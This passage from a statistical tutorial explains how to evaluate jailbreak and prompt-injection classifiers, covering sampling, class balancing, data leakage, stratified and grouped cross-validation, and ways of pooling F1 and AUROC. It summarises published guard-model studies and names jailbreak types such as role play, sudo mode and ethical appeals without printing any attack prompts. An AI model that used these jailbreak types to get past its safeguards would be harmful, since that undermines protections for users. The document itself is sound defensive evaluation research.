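| Draws | Benign prompts scored, with repeats | Share of benign prompts reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,405 | 10% |
| 5 | 7,025 | 42% |
| 10 | 14,050 | 66% |
| 30 | 42,150 | 96% |

Thirty draws still miss about 540 benign prompts.

Suppose we test A this way, with its training finished and its threshold fixed. On the full collection, it catches 1,293 of the harmful prompts (92%) and flags 206 of the benign ones (1.5%). Every draw contains the same 1,405 harmful prompts, and A gives each of them the same score every time, so its TPR is 92.0% in all thirty draws, with a standard deviation of zero. That zero comes from reusing the same harmful prompts and is not evidence that the TPR estimate is precise. Another 1,405 jailbreaks from the same sources would typically move the TPR by about 0.7 percentage points, and jailbreaks from elsewhere could move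 it a lot more.

The FPR does vary between draws. An average draw has 21 false alarms with a standard deviation of about 4, so most draws give an FPR between 0.9% and 2.1%. All of this noise comes from leaving out 90% of the benign prompts each time. Averaging over more draws brings the figure closer to 1.5%, the FPR we would get by scoring every benign prompt once. That also means scoring fewer benign prompts than ten draws do (13,735 against 14,050), unless the evaluator saves the scores and reuses them across draws. The balanced draws also give A a precision of about 98%, compared with 86% on the full collection, as expected from the precision formula.

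Subsampling makes sense when scoring is expensive, for example when every prompt goes to a large language model through a paid service. Even then, one larger sample is usually better than several small ones that overlap, and it doesn't have to be balanced. An evaluator who can afford to score 5,000 prompts could use all 1,405 harmful prompts and 3,595 benign ones.

### Balancing the training data

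The other good reason to undersample is for training, because a classifier trained on ten benign prompts for every harmful one may learn to flag very little. Suppose the training set is 80% of the collection, or 1,124 harmful and 10,988 benign prompts. A developer could undersample by keeping 1,124 of the benign prompts and dropping the other 9,864, or oversample by repeating harmful prompts until there are 10,988, so that each appears about ten times. Class weights have nearly the same effect as oversampling but need no copies. The developer multiplies the training penalty for an error on a harmful prompt by 10,988 / 1,124 = 9.8.

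All three methods raise the classifier's scores. If the scores are accurate probabilities, each prompt's odds of being harmful equal the odds of harm in the training data multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the prompt. Balancing raises the training odds from 1 to 9.8 to even, so it multiplies every prompt's odds by 9.8. A prompt that scores 0.5 after balanced training would have scored 1 / (1 + 9.8) = 0.093 after training on the original mix.

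Real classifiers follow this rule only roughly. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier with balanced training acts much like one with ordinary training and a threshold of 0.093, so it catches more attacks and raises more false alarms than ordinary training would at 0.5. Comparing the two at 0.5 mostly shows the effect of the threshold, and it is fairer to compare their TPRs at the same FPR.

### Resampling before the split

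Developers should split the data first, then balance only the training set. If they balance the whole dataset before splitting it, the test set will be balanced too and will no longer resemble the data the classifier will receive in use.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do about it*, compared undersampling before and after making the cross-validation folds. Their simulated data had 5% positives and 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, so no classifier could do better than chance and the true AUPRC was 0.05. The scores were close to their true values when they made the folds first and undersampled only the training folds, but every score was too high when they undersampled first. This is expected for AUPRC, because a useless classifier scores about 0.5 on balanced data.

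Oversampling before the split does more damage because it puts copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. If we oversample the harmful prompts in the Do Anything Now collection up to 13,735 and then make an 80/20 split, about 99.96% of the harmful test prompts have an exact copy in the training set. The classifier can then get a good TPR by memorizing prompts. Augmentation, or adding reworded versions of existing prompts, causes a milder form of the same problem. With one reworded copy of each prompt, 80% of the test prompts would have their other version in the training set.

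Blagus and Lusa (2015) measured the size of this error in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (*BMC Bioinformatics*). They trained decision trees on simulated datasets with 10% positives and no real difference between the classes, so the correct AUROC was 0.5. They compared random undersampling, plain oversampling, and SMOTE as ways to balance the classes. SMOTE creates new positives at random points between a real positive and one of its nearest neighbours. It needs numerical features, so a developer would have to apply it to a numerical representation of the prompts, not to the text.

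With the split first, the average AUROC over 1,000 simulations was 0.5 for every method. With balancing first and 100 samples per dataset, the AUROC was too high by these amounts:

| Balancing before the split | Excess AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random undersampling | 0 |
| SMOTE, 1 new sample per positive | 0.11 |
| SMOTE, 2 new samples per positive | 0.18 |
| SMOTE, 5 new samples per positive | 0.29 |
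| Plain oversampling | 0.40 |

With plain oversampling, a classifier that had learned nothing real appeared to have an AUROC of about 0.9. Undersampling showed no such bias because it makes no copies and AUROC doesn't depend on class balance. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg did find a higher AUROC when they undersampled first, but they used a single simulated dataset with only about 75 positives to train on, so the increase could easily be chance.

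Blagus and Lusa also reanalysed 16 real classification tasks. Their worst example was predicting breast cancer relapse from gene activity, where SMOTE gave an AUROC of 0.91 in the wrong order and 0.54 in the right one. On a hepatitis dataset, the wrong order made oversampling look like the best method when it was the worst. The bias was very small on the largest datasets and on easy tasks. Jailbreak datasets often contain thousands of prompts, and classifiers often score highly on them, so both exceptions could apply and the excess may be much smaller than 0.40.

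*Uncovering Data Leakage in Imbalanced Datasets with Popular Machine Learning Pipelines*, a study of more than thirty datasets, also found that leakage from oversampling can severely distort results, but that most other kinds of leakage have little effect on average. imbalanced-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* warns against resampling the entire dataset before splitting it, and the resampling steps described in tidymodels' *common pitfalls* skip the evaluation data by default.

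### Thirty runs on jailbreak prompts

Hawkins and colleagues used repeated random splitting to compare eight jailbreak classifiers. They combined the Do Anything Now collection with 78 jailbreaks from an earlier study, for a total of 1,483 harmful and 13,735 benign prompts. This table gives the mean over 30 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier misses.

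| Classifier | Input | TPR, % | FNR, % | Accuracy, % | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Word frequencies | 84.8 (1.5) | 15.1 (1.5) | 88.7 (0.7) | 0.954 (0.004) |
| Extra Trees | Word frequencies | 95.7 (1.1) | 4.2 (1.1) | 96.5 (0.6) | 0.986 (0.002) |
| LightGBM | Word frequencies | 93.3 (1.1) | 6.6 (1.1) | 94.7 (0.5) | 0.987 (0.002) |
| BD-LSTM | Tokens | 93.3 (1.1) | 12.0 (1.1) | 84.3 (1.2) | 0.854 (0.003) |
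| Extra Trees | BERT features | 73.1 (6.5) | 26.7 (6.5) | 82.6 (3.0) | 0.904 (0.024) |
| LightGBM | BERT features | 78.4 (5.8) | 21.5 (5.8) | 84.0 (3.2) | 0.906 (0.022) |
| Logistic regression | BERT features | 81.0 (5.5) | 18.9 (5.5) | 83.8 (3.0) | 0.912 (0.018) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Prompt text | 98.3 (0.6) | 1.7 (0.6) | 98.4 (0.3) | 0.997 (0.002) |

Extra Trees and LightGBM combine many decision trees, and BD-LSTM is a neural network that processes the prompt token by token. For the rows marked "BERT features", Hawkins and colleagues used BERT only to turn each prompt into numbers and trained a separate classifier on those numbers.

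The BD-LSTM row contains an error. Its FNR and TPR add up to 105.3%, but they should add up to 100%, as they do to within 0.2 percentage points in the other seven rows. The TPR and its standard deviation are identical to those of LightGBM in the row above, so someone probably copied them by mistake. If the FNR is right, the TPR should be 88.0%.

Fine-tuned BERT clearly leads, with a TPR 2.6 percentage points above that of the next best, Extra Trees on word frequencies. The standard deviations are 0.6 points for BERT and 1.1 for Extra Trees, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the paper calls the 30 runs independent even though their training sets must overlap heavily, and it says that BERT "significantly outperforms" the others without reporting a significance test.

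Hawkins and colleagues don't report an FPR, but readers can work one out from the accuracy:

FPR = 1 − (accuracy − p·TPR) / (1 − p)

Fine-tuned BERT's calculated false positive rate is 1.6% if the test sets kept the original balance of harmful and benign prompts, and 1.5% if half the prompts were harmful. With a false positive rate of 1.6%, precision would be about 38% if 1% of prompts were harmful.

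The bigger doubt is about augmentation. Hawkins and colleagues translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms, and found that this improved accuracy. They don't say whether they did this before or after the split, and they planned to release their code only after the paper was accepted. If augmentation came first, many test prompts had a reworded copy in the training set, and all 30 runs had the same bias, which would not show up in the standard deviations. Fine-tuned BERT might also have gained more than the word-frequency models, since it is better at recognising paraphrases. The size of the dataset makes a large distortion unlikely, but even a small one would matter at a TPR of 98.3%.

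### Holding out whole types of jailbreak

A random split puts every type of jailbreak in both the training set and the test set. To imitate new attacks, Hawkins and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on all types but one and tested it on the type left out. They added benign prompts in the original ratio.

| Type left out of training | What the prompt does | Labelled examples | AUROC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
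| Character role play | asks the model to play a part | 112 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Superior model | tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 38 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | invokes an administrator mode | 22 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 34 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | argues that breaking the rules is right | 10 | 0.99 | 92% |

The classifier had its lowest TPR on ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues attribute to these being the least similar to the other jailbreaks. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking belong to one family, so the training data included jailbreaks closely related to each.

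Real new attacks would probably be harder to detect than the ones in this test. Most of the jailbreaks had no type label, so Hawkins and colleagues trained other BERT models to assign one. They report the accuracy of these models only as above 80%, so some prompts of the "missing" type probably stayed in the training set under the wrong label. They report neither the final number of prompts of each type nor any standard deviations. A TPR of 92% is impossible with exactly ten prompts, so the automatic labels must have added some ethical appeals, but the figure may still be based on a couple of dozen prompts or fewer.

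### Does balanced training help?

Two papers from 2026 tested how training balance affects guard models. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open language models and used another model to label each response. A prompt-response pair counts as harmful if the response complies with a malicious request, so a refused jailbreak counts as safe. Only 3.66% of the 41,944 pairs are harmful. The task differs from judging prompts alone, but the training problem is the same.

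They fine-tuned five classifiers and tried six strategies for each: the ordinary loss, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, oversampling combined with weights, and focal loss, which reduces the penalty on examples the classifier already gets right. Oversampling and undersampling raised the harmful share of the training data to 20%, while the test set kept its natural 3.56%. For each classifier, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data and used F1 to settle near ties.

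| Classifier | Strategy chosen | AUPRC on test data | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 | ordinary loss | 0.683 | 0.695 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | oversampling | 0.646 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.807 |
| WildGuard 7B | oversampling | 0.685 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | focal loss | 0.706 | 0.654 |

No strategy was consistently best, and undersampling never was. One likely reason is that reaching 20% by undersampling discards about 85% of the safe pairs. But Mishra and colleagues don't give the scores of the losing strategies, so undersampling may have lost narrowly. The validation set has only about 190 harmful pairs, so a recall difference of 0.02, their limit for a near tie, is about four pairs. Another seed could plausibly have changed some of the winners. Recall is also an odd criterion for choosing a strategy, since a classifier can raise it just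 by flagging more pairs, whether harmful or safe. Because each classifier appears with only one strategy, the results don't show whether weighting caused Llama Guard's large lead.

Chu and colleagues compared training sets directly when they built TWGuard, their Taiwanese version of Llama Guard. They trained it once on 16,267 prompts with the dataset's own 7.18% unsafe share, and once on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts. A third version used a balanced set of 1,078 prompts without the unsafe prompts that a language model had written. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe, so it's possible to turn the published rates back into counts:

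| Training set | Unsafe prompts caught, of 133 | False alarms, of 532 | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share, 16,267 prompts | 125 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Balanced, 2,336 prompts | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Balanced without augmentation, 1,078 prompts | 130 | 9 | 0.956 | 0.952 |

Chu and colleagues say the natural share cut the FPR about fivefold compared with the larger balanced set and nearly ninefold compared with the smaller one. Those ratios come from 1 false alarm with the natural share, 5 with the larger balanced set and 9 with the smaller one, apparently in a single training run for each version. The balanced versions also caught slightly more unsafe prompts, so much of the difference could arise because balancing shifts the scores. A higher threshold might have removed most of the extra false alarms.

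The comparison also changes both the ratio of safe to unsafe prompts and the amount of training data. Both of the larger training sets have about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the natural one has about 15,100 safe prompts and the balanced one only 1,168. The classifier trained on the natural set may have raised fewer false alarms simply because it was trained on thirteen times as many safe prompts.

Leakage is also some risk here. Chu and colleagues took 882 safe prompts from the chatbot data and had a language model write three candidate unsafe variants of each. They added the selected variants to the pool before splitting it, so variants of the same prompt could end up on both sides of the split. Any leakage probably didn't raise recall much, since the version trained without any of these variants had the highest recall.

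A cleaner test would train every version on all 16,267 prompts and change only the class weights. It would also use several seeds for each setting and choose thresholds that give every version the same FPR.

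## Stratified cross-validation

In repeated random splitting, each prompt appears in a test set a random number of times. Cross-validation instead divides the pool into k equal parts, or folds, and uses each one as the test set once. Stratified cross-validation also gives every fold the same share of harmful prompts as the whole pool.

### The procedure

1. Choose k, usually 5 or 10.
2. Shuffle the harmful prompts and cut them into k parts, as equal in size as the numbers allow.
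3. Do the same with the benign prompts.
4. Join one harmful part and one benign part to make each fold.
5. Train the classifier on k − 1 folds, score the prompts in the remaining fold, and save the scores.
6. Repeat step 5 until every fold has been the test set once, training from scratch each time.

The Do Anything Now collection divides evenly into five folds, each with 281 harmful and 2,747 benign prompts. Developers who balance the classes should do so only in the k − 1 training folds.

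Like random splitting, stratified cross-validation evaluates a method for training a classifier. If classifier A is already trained and has a fixed threshold, an evaluator should just score every prompt once.

Repeated stratified cross-validation reruns the whole procedure with new shuffles to show how much the result depends on the shuffle. R repetitions take R × k training runs and give each prompt R scores, each from a classifier that didn't train on it. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repetitions as the accepted practice. That is easy with a word-frequency model, but ten repetitions of ten folds would mean fine-tuning a guard model 100 times, so a few repetitions are more realistic for guard models.

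Thirty random 80/20 splits of the Do Anything Now collection would leave about 19 prompts untested. Six repetitions of five-fold cross-validation also take thirty training runs, but they test every prompt exactly six times. Within a repetition, the test sets don't overlap, but any two training sets share three quarters of their prompts, so the runs are still dependent. The advantage of random splitting is that you can choose the test share and the number of runs separately.

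Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a constructed dataset of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. The standard deviation of accuracy was 5.3 percentage points over 20 unstratified random splits and 1.2 points over 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation. Stratification probably explains only part of the reduction, because each random split tested 18 cases, while each repetition of cross-validation tested all 120.

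### What stratification prevents

Suppose a pool has 40 harmful prompts among 1,000, and we split it into ten folds without stratifying. A fold has 4 harmful prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so folds with 2 or 6 are common. Each fold has about a 1.4% chance of containing no harmful prompts, and the chance that at least one of the ten contains none is about 13%. TPR and AUROC are undefined for such a fold. Some software stops with an error, and some silently skips the fold or enters a zero.

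Stratification puts exactly 4 harmful prompts in each fold, which also keeps the training sets similar. Without it, a test fold with extra harmful prompts leaves fewer for training, so the classifier is trained on a lower share of harmful prompts than the test fold contains.

Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, tested the effect of stratification with more than half a million runs of two simple learning methods. Cross-validation with few folds, and so with smaller training sets, underestimated accuracy. Stratification reduced this error. On one dataset, it raised the estimate by 2.8 percentage points with two folds and 1.9 with five. It reduced the variance only slightly. Kohavi looked only at accuracy, which depends little on the rare class in unbalanced data, so the benefit for a TPR could well be larger.

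### What stratification leaves alone

The pool still has only 40 harmful prompts, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points of the overall TPR, whatever the value of k.

Stratification also copies the pool's share of harmful prompts into every fold, whether or not that share is realistic. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, used five stratified folds to evaluate their own detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They report that flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 84.4%, which implies that about 73% of the prompts are harmful. The detector's F1 was about 98.6% in every fold. If its FPR was 1%, that F1 would correspond to a TPR of about 97.6%. If 1% of prompts were harmful instead, the same FPR and TPR would give an F1 of about 66%.

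The attacks in the test set can also differ from those a deployed classifier will face. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split, where the test prompts shared templates and attack types with the training prompts. When most test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training, accuracy dropped to 75.5%. Stratifying the random split by label wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because every template would still have appeared in both the training and test sets. Keeping all prompts from the same template or source in one fold addresses part of the problem.

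### Tuning needs an inner loop

Developers often use cross-validation to choose settings, such as a learning rate or a threshold, and then report the best setting's score on the same folds. That score is too high because the setting did best partly by chance on those prompts.

Suppose a developer tries 20 classifier settings that all have a true TPR of 90%, and tests each on the same 40 harmful prompts. If their misses were independent, the best setting would catch about 39 of the 40 on average, for an apparent TPR of 98%. Real settings tend to miss the same prompts, so the overestimate would usually be smaller.

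Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied this with random data in which the two classes didn't differ at all. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and compared the winning scores with results on independent data. As a remedy they tested nested cross-validation, which *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes as giving an almost unbiased estimate of the true error. For each outer fold, the developer does the following:

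1. Set the outer fold aside.
2. Split the remaining prompts into stratified inner folds.
3. Train and score every candidate setting on the inner folds, and choose the best setting and its threshold.
4. Retrain with that setting on all the prompts outside the outer fold.
5. Score the outer fold once, with the threshold already fixed.

The reported results come from the outer folds. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, nested cross-validation takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs. *EasyClassifier* (2026), a program for researchers who don't write code, uses it by default only for datasets of up to 2,000 rows. For larger datasets, it sets aside 20% of the data at the start and tests the selected classifier on that part. Different settings or classifiers can be selected in different outer folds, so a nested score describes the whole selection procedure rather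 than any one classifier.

After the evaluation, a developer can run the same selection procedure on the whole pool and deploy the resulting classifier. The outer-fold score is its performance estimate, since no unused prompts remain to test it on. Nesting is unnecessary if the developer fixed every setting in advance or has a large separate test set to use once at the end.

Choosing only a threshold takes much less computation. Goehausen and Sousa set aside 15% of each training set, used it to decide when to stop training, and picked the threshold with the highest F1 on it. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which looks like a wide spread, though Goehausen and Sousa describe it as tight clustering. F1 varied only from 98.48% to 98.68%, probably because few prompts scored between 0.20 and 0.65 and because false alarms have little effect on F1 when 73% of prompts are harmful. The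 FPR could have varied a lot more.

For their overall results, they apply one threshold to every prompt. They describe choosing it either by taking the median of the five thresholds, 0.50, or by searching the held-out predictions for the threshold that gives the highest F1 with an FPR of at most 1%. The search makes the results optimistic, but the effect is probably small because only one threshold is chosen using over 12,000 prompts.

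A low target FPR requires many benign prompts in the inner data. If we split the 200 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts from the example of A and B into five folds, each training set has 1,600 benign prompts. Setting aside 15% of them gives 240, and an FPR of 1% would then be two or three false alarms. Five inner folds would provide held-out scores for all 1,600, but would require five more training runs per outer fold.

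### Three ways to compute F1

Five-fold cross-validation is common in work on jailbreaks. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) reports five-fold F1 scores for classifiers that use a model's internal representations. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) gives the mean and standard deviation of each metric over five folds. But an F1 score over five folds can be calculated in several ways.

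Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, distinguish three calculations:

- **Average F1:** compute F1 in each fold and take the mean.
- **F1 of the averages:** average precision and recall over the folds, then compute F1 from those two averages.
- **Pooled F1:** add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all the folds, then compute F1 once.

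Their first example is a real text classifier on 1,504 documents, 1% of them positive, with four stratified folds.

| Fold | Negatives | Positives | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 372 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 3 | 372 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 24% | 100% | 38% |
| 4 | 372 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| Average of folds | | | | | 60% | 94% | 69% |
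| Counts added up | 1,489 | 15 | 14 | 19 | 42% | 93% | 58% |

The average F1 is 69%, the F1 of the averages is 73% and the pooled F1 is 58%, all from the same predictions. Fold 3 contains 13 of the 19 false alarms. All 13 count in the pooled calculation, but in the averages they can lower the result of only one of the four folds. Fold 1, with a perfect result on three positives, has the same weight in the averages as fold 3.

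In the second example, each of the four folds has four positives, and the classifier catches 2, 0, 4 and 4 of them with no false positives. It flags nothing in the second fold, so that fold's precision is 0/0. The pooled F1 is 77%. If that fold's precision and F1 are counted as zero, the average F1 is 67% and the F1 calculated from average precision and recall is 68%. If the software skips the fold, which is the one where the classifier did worst, these two figures rise to 89% and 91%.

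Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 cases a million times to find out which way of calculating F1 comes closest to the true value. In their main simulation, the classifier's true precision and recall were both 80%, so its true F1 was also 80%. Pooled F1 was almost unbiased, with a bias about a hundred times smaller than that of the other methods.

The bias is easy to calculate for the hardest case, where 1% of examples are positive and each fold has just one positive. The classifier then flags nothing in about 16% of folds. Average F1 is about 75% if those folds count as zero and about 90% if the software skips them.

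Even without empty folds, average F1 tends to be too low. F1 rises steeply when there are few true positives and flattens out as their number grows, so in a small fold, missing one more harmful prompt by chance lowers F1 more than catching one more raises it. Adding the counts across folds before calculating F1 avoids the steep range. Forman and Scholz also note that average F1 favours classifiers that raise more false alarms, because a classifier that flags fewer prompts is more likely to flag none in some fold. This bias matters for jailbreak filters, which often need a high threshold.

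The three calculations give closer results when folds are larger and classifiers are better. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) finds that averaging fold scores and computing the score from combined counts give nearly identical results when the data are fairly uniform across folds. With 281 harmful prompts per fold, the choice of calculation would hardly affect the score.

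The problem mostly doesn't affect TPR and FPR. If every fold has the same number of harmful prompts, the average of the fold TPRs equals the pooled TPR. The same holds for FPR when every fold has the same number of benign prompts, and for accuracy when folds are equal in size. Evaluators should compute precision, F1 and MCC from the pooled counts. With repeated cross-validation, they can pool the counts within each repetition, compute the score, and then average over repetitions.

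### Two ways to compute AUROC

There are also two ways to compute AUROC. One is to compute it within each fold and average the results, and the other is to merge the scores from all the folds and compute a single AUROC. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging, the opposite of their advice for F1.

Merging scores across folds can lower the AUROC because each fold's scores come from a different classifier. Suppose one fold has a harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 and a benign one with 0.6, and another has a harmful prompt with 0.5 and a benign one with 0.1. Each classifier scores its harmful prompt above its benign one, so the average AUROC is 1. In the merged list, the harmful prompt with 0.5 is below the benign one with 0.6, so only three of the four harmful-benign pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75.

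Forman and Scholz report a real case with 38 positives in which the AUROCs of the four folds averaged 92% (96%, 91%, 94% and 87%), but the merged AUROC was only 80%. The folds were stratified, so stratification isn't enough to make scores comparable across folds.

Folds with uneven shares of harmful prompts can lower the AUROC computed from the merged scores of all folds. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) explain in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that most classifiers' scores partly reflect the share of positives (here, harmful prompts) in the training data. A fold with more positives than average leaves fewer for training, so its scores tend to be lower. The effect is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single prompt. With 40 harmful prompts among 1,000, the harmful share of the training data is 39/999 when the test prompt is harmful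 and 40/999 when it is benign. A classifier that simply used this share as its score would rank every harmful prompt below every benign one, giving a merged AUROC of 0.

Real classifiers show the same effect. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) trained logistic regression on random data, where the correct AUROC is 0.5, and got an average of 0.23 with leave-one-out. Folds of five cases gave the correct 0.50 when one case in five was positive. When only 10% were positive, a fold of five couldn't match that proportion, and the average stayed below 0.45. The bias was small for classifiers that separated the classes well, so it should matter less for a strong jailbreak detector than for a weak one.

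*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, gives a more typical figure. When labels were shuffled, the merged AUROC for telling native from non-native readers averaged 0.41 for unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 for balanced ones. The average AUROC within folds was 0.49 to 0.51.

Merging does have the advantage of lower variance. In the eye-movement study, it made the intervals for changes in AUROC about 10% narrower. Averaging compares prompts only within folds, so with ten folds it uses a tenth of the possible harmful-benign pairs. Repeating the cross-validation puts different pairs in the same fold and recovers some of the loss. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) discusses another solution, which holds out every harmful-benign pair in turn. With 40 harmful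 and 960 benign prompts, this would take 38,400 training runs, so it is feasible only for classifiers that need very little compute to train.

Baygin and colleagues disagree with Forman and Scholz and generally prefer the curve from merged scores, which they consider more transparent. The average seems better for comparing how well two recipes rank prompts. A deployed system uses one classifier, so whether its scores match those of a classifier trained on different folds matters only if the developer plans to retrain on all the data and keep a threshold chosen during cross-validation. That threshold may not suit the new scores. The most direct check is to apply one threshold to all the folds and see how much the TPR and FPR vary.

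### Choosing k and reporting the result

Five or ten folds suit most jailbreak datasets. With five folds, each classifier trains on 80% of the prompts. Using ten raises that to 90% but requires twice as many training runs. Kohavi found that most estimates were reasonably good at ten folds and recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models. Those experiments used small training sets, where more data still helped noticeably. A fine-tuned model with thousands of prompts may gain little from training on 90% of them instead of 80%, so five folds is a sensible default when training takes a lot of compute.

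With k folds, there must be at least k harmful prompts for every fold to get one, and in practice each fold needs many more.

| Harmful prompts in the pool | Per fold, k = 5 | Effect of one miss on the fold's TPR | Per fold, k = 10 | Effect of one miss on the fold's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 12.5 points | 4 | 25 points |
| 200 | 40 | 2.5 points | 20 | 5 points |
| 1,405 | 281 | 0.4 points | 140 or 141 | 0.7 points |

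Twenty harmful prompts per fold is a reasonable minimum for reporting results fold by fold. With fewer, it is better to use five folds, repeat the cross-validation if training takes little compute, and report pooled counts. With only 40 harmful prompts in total, small differences between classifiers are mostly noise however the data is split.

A paper should give the number of folds and repetitions, the number of harmful and benign prompts per fold, and the data used for tuning. It should also say how it combined F1 and AUROC across folds and how it handled folds where the classifier flagged nothing. Relying on software defaults is not enough. Forman and Scholz checked a version of WEKA, a machine learning package, and found that one interface pooled the counts for F1 and merged the scores for AUROC, while another averaged both metrics across folds, so neither followed their advice.

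An adequate description for the example of A and B could be: "We ran stratified five-fold cross-validation three times, with seeds 1 to 3. Each test fold had 40 harmful and 400 benign prompts. We chose thresholds for a 1% FPR by five-fold cross-validation within the training folds. We computed precision and F1 from counts pooled within each repetition, averaged AUROC over folds, and then averaged every score over the three repetitions." If the paper also published the pooled TP, FP, FN and TN for each repetition, readers could recompute the single-threshold scores at any prevalence.

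## Keeping related prompts on the same side of a split

Random splits and stratified folds both treat prompts as independent, but prompts in jailbreak datasets rarely are. People copy a working jailbreak, change the question at the end and post it again, and dataset builders generate thousands of prompts from a few templates. A random split puts some of these copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the classifier can recognise the test copies without learning much about jailbreaks in general.

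A few copies are enough to cause this. In an 80/20 split, if a template occurs m times in the pool, a test prompt that uses it has roughly this chance of sharing it with at least one training prompt:

1 − 0.2^(m − 1)

That is 80% for two copies, 96% for three and 99.8% for five. Stratifying by label doesn't change this.

A random split measures how well a classifier handles more prompts from the templates and sources it was trained on, so the score is not an estimate of its performance on new templates or sources.

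### How prompts come to be related

The most obvious link between prompts is a shared template. *JailbreaksOverTime* has 3,900 jailbreaks, but Piet and colleagues made 3,000 of them from 76 exploits, an average of 39 prompts per exploit. They drew each day's exploits according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing site, to imitate how popular jailbreaks spread. They attached a different harmful question to each copy, so a search for exact duplicates would miss the repetition.

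Templates can link harmful and benign prompts too. The synthetic dataset in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* combines 12 task templates with 48 short documents. In the random split that gave 100% accuracy, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Separate datasets can also overlap. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in a collection of 18 datasets had an exact copy in another dataset, and that all of these duplicated prompts were benign. Two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, contain attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, and Fomin merged them because they share a system prompt and a goal.

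### Building grouped folds

The remedy is to put related prompts in a group and never divide a group between training and test data.

1. Link prompts that share a template, an original prompt, a conversation or nearly identical text.
2. Merge the links into groups. If prompt 1 is linked to prompt 2 and prompt 2 to prompt 3, all three belong together.
3. Starting with the largest group, put each whole group in the fold where it keeps the numbers of harmful and benign prompts most even.
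4. Count both classes in every fold and search for any text that still appears in more than one.
5. Train and test as in stratified cross-validation, and keep groups together in the inner folds used for tuning as well.

Goehausen and Sousa build groups this way from original prompts and near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, they cut each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters and compare the sets of pieces:

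Jaccard similarity = pieces in both prompts / pieces in either prompt

They link prompts with a similarity of at least about 0.8, which they estimate with a fast approximation called MinHash. They first ran grouped folds without stratification, but couldn't separate the effect of leakage from that of uneven class balance, so they switched to stratified grouped folds. Their main results still come from folds that ignore the groups, and they use the grouped run as a check.

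Text similarity misses many related prompts. Goehausen and Sousa warn that their method can miss prompts that have been heavily paraphrased, translated or encoded. It can also miss prompts that share an unaltered template. For example, two prompts with the same 400-character exploit and unrelated 60-character questions have a similarity of about 400 / (400 + 60 + 60) = 0.77, just below the cutoff. Grouping prompts by known template, or removing the harmful question before comparing texts, is safer.

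Large groups of related prompts limit how evenly the classes can be balanced across folds. Suppose 90 of the 200 harmful prompts in the example of A and B use one template. Five equal folds would have 40 harmful prompts each, but keeping the template's prompts together puts at least 90 in one fold and leaves at most 110 for the other four. An evaluator could use fewer folds, or keep only 40 of the template's prompts and report having done so.

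Prompts that combine two reusable parts, such as an exploit and a harmful question, are harder to split. If every exploit appears with every question, grouping prompts that share either part puts the entire dataset in one group. The evaluator can instead reserve 20% of the exploits and 20% of the questions, and test only on prompts where both parts are reserved. This uses 4% of the prompts for testing and 64% for training, and leaves out the 32% that combine a reserved part with a training part. *The Model's Tell* (2026), a study of attacks that extract confidential text from a model's context, also tests on the mixed combinations. It has one test set with new confidential text, another with new attack templates, and a third where both are new.

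### Choosing what to hold out

The right grouping depends on what the evaluator expects to be new in deployment.

| What stays on one side of the split | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | performance on new prompts, many from known templates |
| Templates | performance on new templates for known types of attack |
| Attack types | performance on types missing from training |
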